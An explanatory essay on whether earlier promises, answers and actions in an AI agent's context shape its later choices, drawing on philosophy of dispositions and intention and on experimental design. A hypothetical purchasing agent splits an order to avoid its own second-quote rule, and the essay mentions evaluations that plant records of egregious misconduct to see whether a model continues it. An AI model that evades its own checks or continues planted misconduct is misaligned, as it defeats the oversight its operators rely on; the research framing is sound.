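# Whether commitments made in context change how an AI agent later behaves

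## Weights, context and an agent's own record

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or an ordering system to take actions. Its weights, the numbers inside the model, stay the same while it works. Each step adds what the agent has written and what its tools have returned to its context, the text it reads. Earlier answers, promises and actions therefore remain in the context and can affect what the agent does next. Much of the direct evidence on this influence comes from 2026 preprints.

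Suppose an agent buys equipment for a small company. At step 3, while planning, it writes that it will get a second quote before any order above $5,000, a rule that does not appear in its instructions. At step 60 it has one quote, for $7,200, which expires in an hour. A second supplier couldn't answer until tomorrow, so the agent has a reasonable argument for skipping the second quote. What could physically make the sentence from step 3 count against the deadline?

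A human buyer would be influenced by memory, and perhaps by discomfort at going back on their word. The influence of step 3 is easier to trace in a language model, because anything from that step could remain in very few places.

### What goes into each word

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software first splits the text into them and gives each its own number. The model calculates the probabilities by combining these numbers with its weights, which are values (usually billions of them) fixed by training. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again.

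Apart from random sampling, then, the weights and the text so far determine the agent's output at each step. The weights are the same at step 60 as at step 3, so the promise can affect later behavior only if it, or something it led to, is in the text.

Researchers often measure the effect of an earlier sentence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two possible answers. For yes/no questions, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, adds up the probabilities of the different ways a model can begin to write "Yes", does the same for "No", and takes the logarithm of the first sum divided by the second. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 to about 88%. The scale is useful because the same change in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. Suppose the promise adds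 2 to the log-odds that the purchasing agent asks for another quote. If the agent would otherwise ask half the time, it now asks about 88% of the time. If the deadline had already lowered the log-odds to −4, the promise raises the probability only from about 2% to about 12%, and most observers would conclude that the agent had ignored the promise.

### Why step 3 is still there at step 60

A model's context is all the text it can draw on when it produces its next output, including its own earlier turns. The context window is the maximum amount of text the context can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares the window to working memory, distinguishes it from the large body of text the model was trained on, and gives a size of up to a million tokens for the company's current models.

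The context is divided into labelled turns. System turns hold the operator's standing instructions, user turns hold requests, and assistant turns hold what the model has written. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, adds a developer role between system and user. It explains that the labels mark how much weight the content should have, with system text ranked highest and assistant text lowest. The purchasing agent's own promise is therefore meant to have less authority than anything its user wrote, though its actual effect on the agent's behaviour may not match that ranking.

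An agent is a model run in a loop. In Bolin's description, a program combines the instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. In the second case, the program runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This may happen hundreds of times before the user gets a message. Each old text is an exact prefix of the new one, so the input at step 60 starts with everything the model received at step 3, followed by the promise and everything added since. The model reads its own earlier words as input, alongside price lists and e-mails from suppliers.

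A model normally has no private memory of a promise apart from the text in its context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. Providers save the intermediate calculations for an unchanged prefix, so "rereading" is a slightly loose word for what the hardware does. This caching changes the cost of processing the old text, but the text is still part of the context.

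Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the purchasing agent might have formed its rule there and never repeated it in its visible output. Anthropic keeps this reasoning in context by default for its newer models, but for older ones its interface removes the reasoning from earlier turns. On an older model, a rule that appeared only in the private reasoning could be gone after the user's next message.

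A sentence can also be in the context and still have little effect because there is so much else to read. A promise about second quotes, for example, might take up twenty tokens. In *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, Isabella He ran a research agent through eight long documents, and by the end the context held about 335,000 tokens. File contents made up 96% of them, and the agent's own running text made up under 2%. The tutorial also describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall details as the context fills.

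### When the record is shortened or rewritten

Long tasks eventually outgrow the context window or cost too much to keep resending. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary instead of the original. In Isabella He's demonstration, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it. Of the six details from the documents that she checked for, the summary kept the three central facts but lost three obscure figures from appendix tables. This was one run, and she had picked the obscure figures because she expected them to be lost, but the purchasing agent's commitment could lose detail in the same way. A summary might keep "be careful with large orders" but drop "second quote above $5,000". Anthropic's default summary prompt covers the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned, and a standing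 promise about a future order doesn't quite fit any of these. Developers can write their own prompt and explicitly ask for promises to be included.

Compaction can also change whose words the promise appears to be. Anthropic's documentation on preserved thinking recommends putting the summary in a user message, together with the next instruction. The agent then sees a report of its promise in the user's turn instead of its own sentence beginning "I will". The people who run an agent cannot always check the wording, because OpenAI's current method, as Bolin explains, returns part of the compacted conversation in encrypted form.

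A lighter remedy is to delete old tool results but keep the agent's own text. If the agent committed to a rule after reading about a supplier that overcharged, the rule may then stay in the context after the evidence for it is gone.

An agent with memory files writes notes to storage outside the context and reads them back later, perhaps in another session. A promise written in such a file can outlast the conversation if the agent later opens the file.

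People can also write part of an agent's record by placing text in the model's turns as if the model had produced it. This text is called prefill. Anthropic uses the word narrowly, for the unfinished opening of a reply that the model then continues. Its interface rejects such openings for models later than the Claude 4.5 generation, but still lets developers write earlier assistant turns. Researchers use the term more broadly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) count three forms: doctored private reasoning, a doctored opening of about 25 words, and a whole invented turn from earlier in the conversation.

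Much of the experimental work on commitments depends on prefill, which lets an experimenter compare two conversations that differ only in what the model supposedly said. However, a model may recognise that the words are not its own, an ability Wang and colleagues call prefill awareness. Some providers have also begun to restrict such editing. On Claude Fable 5.1, a recent model, Anthropic checks whether anyone has altered the conversation before a block of private reasoning. If so, it rejects the request by default for accounts opened since 31 August 2026, though developers can avoid the error by removing the reasoning.

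### Learning from context and learning from training

The idea that text alone can change a model's behaviour is an old one in this field, where it is called in-context learning. Varughese's *What is in-context learning?* gives the simplest sort of case. A prompt contains one film review labelled "positive", another labelled "negative", and a third with no label, and the model supplies the missing label. The model computes P(y | x, C), the probability of an output y given a new input x and the examples C. The weights stay the same throughout, and with other examples in C the model would do a different task.

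In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which adjusts its weights and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The change is present at the start of every later conversation, even when the context is empty, whereas an example in a prompt affects the model only while the example, or some trace of it, remains in the text. Fine-tuning and prompting with examples are mathematically connected, but the connection does not affect this practical difference.

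*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar notation for agents. It writes p(a | x, ∅) for the probability of an action a in a situation x when no context has accumulated, and p(a | x, c) for its probability after a context c has built up. For the purchasing agent, x is the situation with the expiring offer, a is placing the order, and c is the record of steps 1 to 59. Comparing these two probabilities doesn't isolate the effect of the promise, because c also contains the price lists, the e-mails and everything else the agent has read. Isolating it requires keeping all of that the same and changing only the sentence from step 3. Very few deployed agents will ever go through both versions, which is why so much of the evidence comes from constructed conversations.

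### Answers, promises and actions

Here, a commitment is an earlier answer, promise or action in the context that is presented as the model's own and bears on a later choice. An experimenter may have written it. The purchasing agent could acquire three quite different kinds of commitment.

The agent might have answered a question. Suppose that at step 10 the user asks whether the first supplier is reliable, and the agent says yes. This answer does not oblige the agent to do anything, but it is still in its context at step 60, when the agent must judge whether that supplier's price is fair. Armstrong's experiments isolate this situation. He puts a yes or a no into the model's turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, so that the two conversations differ by a single token. He then asks a different question about chess and compares the log-odds of the second answer. *Beyond Sycophancy*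 (2026) instead varies the source of the planted position, attributing the same position to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. This helps to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the model having made it.

The sentence at step 3 is a promise. Unlike an answer, it names an act and the condition that calls for it, so an observer can later tell whether the agent kept it. That also makes it the kind of commitment other people are most likely to rely on. For example, a manager who reads the plan may see no need to check large orders.

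An agent might also have begun a course of action without announcing it. Suppose that at step 40 it split a $7,000 purchase into two $3,500 orders, neither of which needed a second quote. Its context now contains a small precedent. At step 60 it could do the same again, stop and get the quote, or report the earlier split. The misalignment-continuation evaluations that Wang and colleagues discuss use much more serious cases. The model receives a record in which it has apparently already begun some egregious misconduct, and the evaluators observe whether it continues.

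An agent's earlier answers, promises and actions may affect its later behavior for different reasons. An answer may provide information, a promise may act as an instruction the agent gives itself, and a record of past actions may work much like the examples in in-context learning. Any of these effects could be strong where the others are weak.

### Three questions about the purchasing agent

Testing whether the commitment changes what the agent does at step 60 requires comparing it with an otherwise identical agent that never made the commitment. Observing only the agent that made it isn't enough, because that agent might have got the second quote anyway, and if it skips the quote, the promise may still have had some effect that the deadline outweighed.

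The people responsible for the agent may be unable to foresee what it will do at step 60. The developer probably tested the model on short, fresh conversations, and the company's manager may have read the plan at step 3 and nothing after it. By step 60, the agent is working from a context that neither of them has read and that a summary may have rewritten.

If the company wants second quotes, it could rely on the agent's own sentence from step 3 or have someone fine-tune the model on examples of careful purchasing. Fine-tuning would also affect next month's orders, and possibly behaviour unrelated to purchasing. The agent's sentence is lost when the conversation ends, unless a summary or a memory file carries it forward.

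## In what sense a fixed model's dispositions can change

Fine-tuning the purchasing agent on careful examples would change its weights, but the sentence it wrote at step 3 does not. The weights fix one function from text to output, so in one sense the model is the same at step 60 as it was at step 1. But an agent that would have accepted a single $7,200 offer at step 1 may insist on a second quote at step 60. If an employee did this, people would say that the employee had become more careful.

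Both descriptions are correct because they describe different things. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. To ascribe a disposition, we therefore have to decide what has the tendency and what counts as a condition. The context could be treated as part of what has the tendency or as part of the conditions.

### Two readings of "disposition"

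Suppose that when the expiring offer arrives, the agent skips the second quote in 40% of runs if its context contains no promise and in 10% if it contains one, with everything else the same.

On one reading, the disposition belongs to the weights, and the context is one of the conditions under which the model acts. The relevant quantity is p(action | situation, context), where both the situation and the context can vary. The weights give the model a 40% tendency to skip the quote when the context contains no promise and a 10% tendency when it contains one. Both tendencies existed before the agent began work and will remain after the conversation ends. Writing the promise only determined which one applied at step 60.

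On the other reading, the disposition belongs to the weights together with the current context. The context then counts as part of the agent, so only the situation can vary. If nothing else in the text matters, this disposition changed at step 3, when the probability of skipping a quote for such an offer fell from 40% to 10%. Any later addition to the context could change it again.

The two quantities are p_W(a | x, c) and p_{W,c}(a | x), where W is the weights, a the action, x the situation and c the context. They have the same value for every text, so no experiment could show which reading is right. People choose between them according to what they want to generalise about. A developer assessing what training achieved is interested in the weights across all the contexts that customers might supply. The company's manager wants to know what one agent, in the middle of one task, would do if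 an offer came in now.

### Finks and masks

Philosophers have had a similar argument about glasses and electrical wires, starting from the simple conditional analysis. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states it roughly as follows: a thing is disposed at a certain time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at that time. For a language model, "would" has to mean "would with a certain probability". Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, allows for this by counting probabilistic dispositions as one type among several.

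Lewis thinks the analysis is false and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) retells Martin's example, in which a wire counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. An electro-fink is a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A dead wire attached to one would conduct electricity if touched, so the simple analysis wrongly classes it as live. If the device instead works in reverse and cuts off a live wire on contact, the analysis wrongly classes that wire as dead.

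A disposition is finkish if the stimulus that should bring it out makes it disappear. An agent with a long context could have a disposition like this. Suppose the promise is still in the context at step 59, and the offer then arrives with a ninety-page catalogue attached. The catalogue pushes the context past its limit, the program replaces the context with a summary that leaves out the promise, and the agent accepts the offer. Until the offer arrived, the weights and context together were disposed to get a second quote, but its arrival removed the promise on which that disposition depended. A manager who had read the whole context at step 59 would have wrongly predicted that the agent would get a second quote. The offer could also create a disposition that wasn't there before, if it led the agent to open a memory file containing a promise from an earlier session.

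Lewis repairs the analysis by adding a cause and a period of time. On his version, the thing must have some intrinsic property B, one that doesn't depend on its surroundings. If the stimulus arrived and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together have to cause the response, and B would have to be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. This gives the right answer about the catalogue. If the promise had stayed in the context until the agent decided, it would have helped to cause the second quote, so the agent had the disposition at step 59.

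Johnston describes a different way for the simple analysis to fail. A packing company learns that when a glass cup breaks, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. It puts a support inside a cup to prevent the deformation. The cup would now survive a knock, but it is as fragile as before, and Johnston says that the packing masks its fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls such masks antidotes, after drugs that save a person who has swallowed poison without changing the poison. He explains that a fink removes the property that underlies a disposition, whereas an antidote interferes with the surrounding conditions that the disposition needs to show itself.

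Bird also gives an example closer to a promise. An irascible man who believes that anger is a sin restrains himself when someone provokes him. If he does it by taking a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, the drug works as a fink. If he bites his tongue, he remains irascible throughout, and his self-control is more like an antidote.

### Whether a commitment masks, triggers or creates a disposition

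If the disposition belongs to the weights, it seems natural to say that the promise masks it. The weights give the agent a tendency to accept expiring offers 40% of the time, and the promise changes the context without changing the weights. Deleting step 3 from the context is like taking the packing out of the cup, and the agent goes back to skipping 40% of the quotes. It does the same in a new conversation without the promise.

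This description works only if there is a normal case to compare against. We know what a cup is like without packing, but a language model never runs without text. The operator's instructions, the user's manner and the deadline may all affect how often it skips a quote. So one could equally say that the deadline masks a standing tendency to be careful.

Handfield and Bird raise a further difficulty in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. They reject some philosophers' suggestion that people have straightforward dispositions to follow rules, which their other dispositions sometimes mask. Their reason is that at least some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and intrinsic to the person. The promise at step 3 is temporary text, but it affects the agent because the weights respond to such text, and this responsiveness is as permanent as any tendency to accept expiring offers. If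 their argument carries over, the weights have one complicated disposition that covers the cases with and without the promise, and there is no simpler disposition for the promise to mask.

Perhaps, then, the promise triggers a disposition. Training may have given the model a general tendency to do what its own earlier turns say it will do, and the sentence at step 3 triggers this tendency much as a blow makes a fragile glass break. Deleting the sentence or starting a new conversation removes the trigger but leaves the tendency in place. Unlike the masking account, this one predicts that if an experimenter puts an unrelated promise into a new conversation, such as to pay only by bank transfer, the agent will tend to keep that one as well. If only promises about second quotes had any effect, the model would more likely be responding to the good sense of the rule than to having promised.

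The remaining possibility is that the promise gives the agent a new disposition. Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same ones. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will suffer for it, but the disposition responsible is the brother's. Two copies of a model's weights are duplicates, even if one is processing a context with the promise and the other a context without it. By Lewis's principle the copies have the same dispositions, so a new disposition can only belong to a copy together with its text. Lewis allows such combinations, and treats a person and a coloured disc as a two-part system that can have a disposition of its own.

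Jennifer McKitrick rejects the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she builds on Sydney Shoemaker's example of his front-door key. If someone changes the lock, the key loses its disposition to open that door, though the key itself is unchanged. The usual reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. McKitrick argues that this reply fails, and says that vulnerability, visibility, recognisability and weight are also dispositions that depend on a thing's surroundings. The encyclopedia entry supports her view, but Park denies that her examples show any extrinsic dispositions. If McKitrick is right, the model's weights themselves can gain a disposition to get second quotes when the promise appears in the context, and lose it when the promise is no longer there.

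Neither deleting step 3 nor starting a new conversation can distinguish between masking, triggering and creating, because all three predict that the agent will return to its 40% rate. Both tests do help to rule out a lasting change in the weights, which would still be there afterwards. By step 60, though, the promise may have led to other text that deleting step 3 doesn't remove. For example, the agent might have e-mailed several suppliers at step 20 to have second quotes ready, and those e-mails could keep it careful after the promise is gone. Running the task again from step 3 without the promise would remove them as well.

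Lewis suspects that part of the dispute over masks is only about how to describe the disposition. One can say that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill, or that the poison is disposed to kill if someone takes it without the antidote. Treating a model's whole context as a condition covers everything in the context that might act as a mask. Bird objects that nobody could list all the antidotes to a poison. A model needs no such list because its context is a finite text, but that text may be several hundred thousand tokens long and never occur again. Someone who knew exactly how the weights respond to it could still infer little about how they will respond to the next offer. For questions about an agent in the middle of a task, it is more useful to ascribe the disposition to the weights and context together. In that sense, a commitment can change what the agent is disposed to do.

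### Defining the effect

Geng and colleagues' definition of a "belief shift" fits this reading. For actions, it is the change from p(a | x, ∅) to p(a | x, c) as the context c builds up. For stated beliefs, the definition replaces the action a with y, the model's answer to a question x about what it believes.

Geng and colleagues point out that a model's answers and actions can differ from what it represents internally, just as people's can differ from their beliefs. So the definition can apply to a model whether or not it has beliefs in any deeper sense.

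This definition concerns probabilities, but a single run gives only one answer. A model that says yes 60% of the time will give different answers in 48% of pairs of independent runs, even if its probabilities haven't changed. For answers on a scale from 0 to 100, Geng and colleagues count movement away from the model's initial side of 50 as positive, and chance can produce that too. If a model answers 42 or 58 with equal probability and the experimenter asks only once at the start, its later answers will on average appear to have moved 8 points away from its initial view. Asking the question several times both before and after the context accumulates guards against both errors.

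In the invented example, the two contexts differ only in the promise, so the promise lowers the rate of skipped quotes by 30 percentage points, from 40% to 10%.

### When saying and doing have a common cause

Comparing agents that happened to make the promise in normal work with those that didn't would be much easier, but it could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the context in half of runs includes an e-mail from the finance director about overspending. The agents that read it write the promise, and later skip the second quote 10% of the time. The others make no promise and skip it 40% of the time. The difference is again 30 points, but the promise may have had no effect, because the e-mail could have caused both the promise and the lower skip rate.

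The weights can also cause both a commitment and the behavior that matches it. A model that training has made cautious will tend to promise to get a second quote and then get one, while a more careless model does neither. A model may even settle on an action before it writes the sentence announcing it. Close agreement between what models say they will do and what they later do is therefore weak evidence that saying it affected their behavior.

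Johnston raises a related problem by imagining an angel that dislikes a gold chalice and shatters it when someone drops it. The chalice breaks as a fragile thing would, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, an agent might get the second quote it promised only because the ordering software rejects large orders without one.

With a language model, unlike with a person, an experimenter can copy the context just before the promise and sample hundreds of continuations from it. All of them start from the same weights and text, but because sampling is random, only some will contain the promise. Chance therefore assigns the promise, as it assigns patients to a drug in a randomized trial. The copy has to end immediately before the promise. If it ended earlier, some continuations could include cautious reasoning that leads to both the promise and the later caution. The method also needs a model that makes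 the promise only some of the time. If it almost always does, there will be hardly any runs without the promise for comparison.

Experimenters usually decide which runs will contain a commitment. They can force one by instructing the model to state a rule or answer yes or no, or plant one by writing it into the model's turn. Forcing leaves the wording to the model, but the instruction stays in the context and may itself affect the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that has to state a rule about second quotes can infer that the user cares about them.

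A planted promise lacks the reasoning that would normally precede it, and the model may recognise that it didn't write the promise. The promise may also be one the model would rarely make. If the agent would make it unprompted in only 5% of runs, an experiment that plants it in every run mostly measures its effect in the other 95%, where the agent had no inclination to promise anything. The effect might be quite different in the 5%, which are the only runs in which a deployed agent would have made the promise.

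### Separating the rule from its owner

Comparing runs that have a planted promise with runs that have none does not separate two influences. The sentence at step 3 adds a rule about second quotes to the context, and it also presents the rule as the agent's own. Separating these influences requires further runs in which the context contains the same rule but attributes it to someone else, such as a colleague. The table extends the invented example.

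| Context at step 60 (invented figures) | Second quote skipped | Odds of skipping | Log-odds of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| Rule attributed to someone else | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| Rule attributed to the agent itself | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |

The total effect is 30 points, of which 15 come from having the rule in the context at all and 15 from ownership, meaning that the rule is attributed to the agent. On the log-odds scale, ownership accounts for about 61% of the total change, because someone else's rule halves the odds of skipping the quote and attributing the rule to the agent then divides them by three. Both figures are correct, so a claim that ownership explains "half the effect" means little unless it comes with a scale.

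Measuring the ownership effect also takes a fair number of runs. With 100 runs per context, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about ±10 points. With 20 runs per context, it is about ±23 points, so the experiment could not rule out an ownership effect of zero.

The result also depends on who the "someone else" is. A rule in the user's turn may work as an instruction, and the agent might follow it more reliably than a rule of its own, which would make the ownership effect negative. A former employee's note that the agent finds in a file has less authority and would probably make ownership look more important. *Beyond Sycophancy* partly addresses this by using both the user and another AI as the "someone else". Moving a rule from the model's turn to a file also changes its position in the context and often its wording, from "I will" to "she always did". Unless the experimenter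 keeps position and wording the same, these differences may account for some of the 15 points.

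## What a commitment does to later reasons

In the invented table, the agent's own rule lowers the rate of skipped quotes from 40% to 10%. The rule might give the agent one more reason for caution to weigh against the deadline. Or it might stop the deadline from counting, or make it seem less pressing. Philosophers have long argued about which of these happens, or ought to happen, when people make a decision. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using some of their answers to design artificial agents.

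### Settling a question in advance

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives the best-known account of what intentions are for. It treats them as elements of partial plans, which settle some questions and leave others for later. At step 3, the purchasing agent settles that large orders need two quotes, but not which supplier will give the second. It can then schedule its work around the extra day that a second quote takes. On Bratman's view, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*.

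*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) argues that people benefit from intentions that resist reconsideration, because they have limited time for reasoning and need to coordinate their actions. For the same reasons, deciding early can be better than waiting until step 60, even though all the facts are in by then. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had already designed an artificial agent around this idea, with plans that limit how much further reasoning it does. A filter discards options that conflict with its current plans, and an override lets through the few that are worth considering anyway. The basic loop that runs a language model has no such filter, so ordering at once remains an option at step 60. Any resistance to it has to come from how the weights respond to the sentence at step 3.

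*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's account into a formal logic for artificial agents. It specifies how committed an agent is by stating when the agent can drop a goal. An intention involves a persistent goal, which the agent pursues until it achieves the goal, knows that it is impossible or finds that it no longer matters. Whether the deadline releases the purchasing agent from its commitment then depends on what its goal was. If the goal was to get a second quote before accepting this offer, the deadline has made that impossible, because the other supplier can't answer until tomorrow. If the goal was to never place a large order on a single quote, the agent can still achieve it by letting the offer lapse.

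The philosopher Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form partly to withstand inclinations they expect to have later. A smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit expects to want a cigarette on Tuesday, and by then may even judge that one would do no harm. A resolution that gave way to that judgement would be useless, so Holton thinks it can be rational not to reconsider it. The sentence at step 3 works as a resolution if the agent wrote it partly to withstand pressure it expected from suppliers.

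Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks how it could be rational to keep an intention that one would abandon on thinking it over again, letting an earlier view prevail over the view one would hold when acting. He criticises Holton and Bratman, and argues that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" later by a story they are taking part in. Hinchman is writing about people, but the description also suits a language model, which produces each step as a continuation of the record so far.

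### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some reasons affect what we should do without being weighed against the reasons that conflict with them. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz calls a reason for or against an action a first-order reason. A deadline, for example, is a first-order reason to order now. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz understands some obligations as "protected reasons", which combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain conflicting reasons. A protected reason needn't be strong, and other reasons can still override it. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is overridden when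 an elderly relative urgently needs help.

Philosophers disagree about what an exclusionary reason excludes. Raz's official answer is that it excludes acting on the competing reasons but leaves people free to think about them. But he also wrote that people who have decided to do something believe they have a reason to disregard further arguments and stop looking for more information. Hatzistavrou treats this as a separate idea, that a decision excludes reconsidering, and argues that a valid decision excludes both reconsidering and acting on the competing reasons. On Raz's official answer, the purchasing agent could write three paragraphs about the deadline and still get the second quote. Searching its reasoning for mentions of the deadline would therefore be a poor test of whether the promise had excluded the deadline as a reason to act.

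Reconsidering a rule also differs from making an exception to it. In one of Hatzistavrou's cases, a diplomat who has given up smoking is negotiating with a dictator for the release of prisoners. The dictator offers him a cigar, and he accepts to avoid giving offence. He has asked whether the rule should apply on this occasion, but not whether it is a good rule. Similarly, an agent that skips one quote may still hold to its rule, and the next large order would be better evidence of whether it does. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that a commitment is more than a tendency to comply. Someone can fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, provided they accept criticism and try to do better.

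### Whether deciding can create a reason

Suppose the rule at step 3 was pointless from the start, because both suppliers sell at the same fixed public prices, and nobody else has read it. Did writing the rule still give the agent a reason to get a second quote? Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, quotes Holton's view that forming an intention can't create a reason, since otherwise people could give themselves reasons for anything simply by intending it. Holton's account of resolutions is meant to avoid this bootstrapping objection, because it can be rational not to reconsider a decision even if making it added no reason for either option.

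Piller also discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone miscalculates and decides to go to Paris, although the reasons are slightly against it. She discovers the mistake soon afterwards, before she has invested anything in the trip. If her intention were a reason to go, it might outweigh the reasons against going, and then she ought to go. Broome thinks she should change her mind.

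Piller replies that promises seem to do what the objection rules out, because making a promise gives a person a reason to keep it. The general fact that promises give reasons already holds, and a person who makes a promise creates something it applies to. Intentions might work the same way. Whether the sentence at step 3 is more like an intention or a promise depends partly on the manager. If she read the plan and stopped checking large orders because of it, the agent has a reason to get the quote that doesn't come from its own say-so.

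Piller does accept Broome's verdict about Paris. He concludes that an irrational intention can't make an action rational, but that sound intentions can still count as reasons. Raz similarly holds that only decisions a person was justified in making are valid exclusionary reasons. Broome himself prefers a requirement on the combination of intending and doing, which a person can satisfy by carrying out the intention or giving it up. Under that requirement, the purchasing agent could comply by getting the quote or withdrawing its rule.

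Denying intentions any role also causes problems. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, points to cases in which a person may rationally choose any of several options. Suppose two suppliers are equally suitable for the second quote and the agent picks one. The reasons for preparing a request to the other are as good as before, but preparing it would now waste effort. Some philosophers therefore hold that an intention gives a reason only when the other reasons leave more than one option open. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, attributes this tie-breaker view to Scanlon and Chang, and the broader view that intending an end gives a reason to take the means to Schroeder and Korsgaard.

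The objection is about which reasons should count. A groundless promise could still affect what a language model does, and an experiment could measure how much.

### Three models of the purchasing agent

These views could lead to different behaviour, as in a new example with invented numbers. Suppose each reason changes the log-odds that the agent skips the second quote by a fixed amount. The deadline adds 3 and the possible harm from an error subtracts 1. Without any commitment, the log-odds are 2, so the agent skips the quote in 88% of runs.

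If the promise is an added reason worth −1.5, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the agent skips 62% of the time. If the promise excludes the deadline from consideration, only the cost of error remains, so the log-odds are −1 and the agent skips 27% of the time. The promise might instead change how the agent reads the deadline. Having written that it is careful with large orders, the agent may suspect that "expires in an hour" is a sales tactic and give the deadline half as much weight. The log-odds are then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent again skips 62% of the time.

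An experimenter who observed 62% couldn't tell whether the commitment had added a reason or discounted the deadline. Observing 27% wouldn't show that the commitment had excluded the deadline from consideration, because an added reason worth −3 would produce the same figure. Making the deadline twice as strong and measuring again would distinguish these explanations.

| What the promise does (invented figures) | Skips with deadline at +3 | Skips with deadline at +6 |
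|---|---|---|
| No promise | 88% | 99% |
| Adds a reason worth −1.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Excludes the deadline | 27% | 27% |
| Halves the deadline's strength | 62% | 88% |

The log-odds in every row are wD − 1 + b, where D is the strength of the deadline, w is the weight the agent gives it and b is whatever the promise adds directly. Measuring at one value of D gives only the sum wD + b, which many combinations of w and b can produce. Repeating the measurement at that value makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate w from b. Raising D by 3 raises the log-odds by 3w, whatever the value of b. That rise is 3 if the promise only adds a reason, 1.5 if it halves the deadline's weight and zero if it excludes the deadline.

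As a control, the experimenter also has to run the stronger deadline without the promise, to check that it is twice as strong for this agent. Twenty runs per condition would be too few to separate 88% from 97%. The experimenter should compare log-odds rather than percentages, because the same added reason cuts skipped quotes by 26 points at the weaker deadline and by only 2 at the stronger one.

A real agent may combine these effects. Raz's protected reasons both add a reason and exclude others, which here would give log-odds of −2.5 and a skip rate of about 8% at either deadline. Bratman's and Holton's accounts suggest that the agent might instead reconsider only in some runs. Suppose it never reopens the question in 70% of runs and gets the quote, but in the other 30% it decides as if it had never promised. It would then skip the quote in 26% of all runs at the weaker deadline and 30% at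 the stronger one, almost the same rates as under exclusion. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would need to measure the probability of skipping in each run just before the agent acts. That probability would be near 27% in every run under exclusion, but with occasional reconsideration it would be near zero in most runs and near 90% or above in the rest.

### Commitment within a single decision

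In the October preprint *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model settles on an action while it reasons. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the model received the whole grid but no record of its earlier moves, so any commitment formed and ended within one decision, unlike a promise that stays in the context for 57 steps.

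The researchers cut the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate answer at each point and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. They defined commitment as the earliest of these points after which the most probable move never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half of the text typically came after the model had settled. In 753 decisions they could find a sentence announcing the move, and in nearly all of these the preference had settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. If the purchasing agent works similarly, its sentence at step 3 may partly report a choice that its earlier reasoning had fixed.

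What the model wrote also changed at the commitment point. The model was reading or describing the grid in 68% of sentences before that point and 29% after it, while the share of sentences working out a solution rose from 25% to 45%. Some of this would happen anyway, since reasoning tends to begin with the situation and move on to the solution. To account for this, Okcu and colleagues ran a placebo comparison that replaced each commitment point with a position taken from reasoning of similar length. Reading fell more at the real commitment points than at the placebo positions. The labels came from gpt-oss-20b itself and are imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, only 73% of the sentences it labelled as reading the grid were labelled correctly.

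This pattern fits the idea that settling a question ends the search for further information, so it gives some support to the exclusion model. The support is weak because the grid doesn't change while the model reasons, and a model that has read it properly has little reason to read it again. The stability after commitment is not evidence of resistance, because the researchers identify the commitment point by looking back for the last change of preference, so no change can follow it.

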